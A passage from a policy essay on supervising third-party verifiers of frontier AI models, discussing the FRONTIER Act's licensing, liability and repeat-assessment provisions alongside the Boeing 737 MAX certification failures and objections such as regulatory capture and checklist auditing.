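In AI, there will be so few reviews that a supervisor could inspect all of them. Suppose a lenient report earns a reviewer $10 million in profit and losing its licence would cost it $50 million. Leniency is then profitable unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds 20%. If the supervisor recognises 70% of the bad reports it inspects, that chance is only 14% when it inspects one report in five, but 70% when it inspects every report. Reading the papers won't reveal everything, so the supervisor should sometimes have a second reviewer repeat the work. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting the Under Secretary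 order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the relevant fault and recommended an adequate remedy. A verifier could protect itself by reporting every fault it can imagine, but readers would then learn less from each warning. Revocation also requires someone to discover the failure, and without repeat assessments that might not happen until there is a catastrophe.

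Its liability rule would make a licensed verifier immune from claims over a catastrophe, except where the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, whereas accountants can be sued over bad audits. A claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules would not be liable. Some protection is justified, because damages from a catastrophe could bankrupt any reviewer and few would take the work without it. But under this rule, a careless verifier would have little to fear from the courts. Making it liable for, say, three years of its fees would keep some of the incentive to be careful, at a cost that an insurer could cover.

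### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do part of its certification work. Boeing pays these employees, but they act for the FAA, which decides which work to delegate and supervises it. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office with about 45 staff oversaw around 1,500 of them.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had triggered the software.

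A House committee that investigated the crashes found that the representatives had not served their intended purpose. In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Representatives knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

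The regulator also failed even when it had evidence of the danger. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX could have more than 15 further fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Better reports from Boeing's staff might not have changed that decision.

The FAA relied on Boeing's description of the software when it judged how much attention the system needed. Supervisors of AI reviewers will face the same difficulty in deciding what to examine themselves. If they learn about a model mainly from its developer, they may assign the dangerous part to the least independent reviewer. Changes made after approval are another weak point, and the FRONTIER Act's seven-day reports would help only if the verifier hears about the change. In 2020, Congress responded to the crashes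 by requiring the FAA to approve Boeing's representatives individually, protecting them from interference, and letting them speak directly to FAA staff. The same protections could help embedded evaluators and the employees who talk to them.

### Objections

A supervisor can become as deferential as the reviewers it supervises. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also exists to promote American business, would appoint the Under Secretary. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating an Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The bill's one outside check is a yearly Government Accountability Office report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent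 of the industry. The report would be better if it also covered the Under Secretary.

Greater independence may not protect a supervisor for long, because politicians who dislike the supervisor can abolish it. In 2025 House Republicans tried to fold the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board into the Securities and Exchange Commission. Spreading supervision over several bodies offers some protection, since a company would have to win over a regulator, an accident investigation board and perhaps a state attorney general.

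Critics of audits also expect them to turn into checklists, and the Nimrod safety case shows how a review can approve a document's form without testing its content. The risk is greatest where the law requires reviewers to check only whether a company followed its framework. Reviewers who must judge whether the framework is adequate can rely less on a checklist, but their conclusions are easier to dispute, and they may use a checklist anyway because it is easier to defend to an inspector. Supervisors can counter this by testing whether reviewers find planted flaws and publishing the results.

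Compulsory review could also need more experts than exist, and the supervisor would recruit from the same small group. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it. Its verification duty would begin only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed a verifier able to take on a client. Developers would therefore not face a duty they couldn't meet, but if nobody qualified for a licence, the largest developers would go unverified indefinitely. A public institute could do the work in the meantime. Governments could also start with the few largest developers, as the bill does, so that scarce experts work where the danger is greatest.

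Standards written today may be useless in two years. By February 2026, one of Anthropic's tests of research ability had saturated. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. This lets the standard improve without a new law, but the requirement has little effect until the profession has accepted some standards. The FRONTIER Act would make officials review their minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. That only works if the officials can recognise obsolete methods, which is another reason for the government to have its own testers.

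A favourable review can also give a developer legal protection. An earlier version of California's SB 813 might have protected developers from liability when someone sued over a certified model, according to an automated summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Supporters can argue that such protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for review. But it also makes a lenient certificate more valuable, since the certificate would protect the company from lawsuits as well as help its reputation. Courts could instead treat a review as one piece of evidence that a company took care, and give it no weight if the company withheld relevant information from the reviewer or changed the model afterwards.
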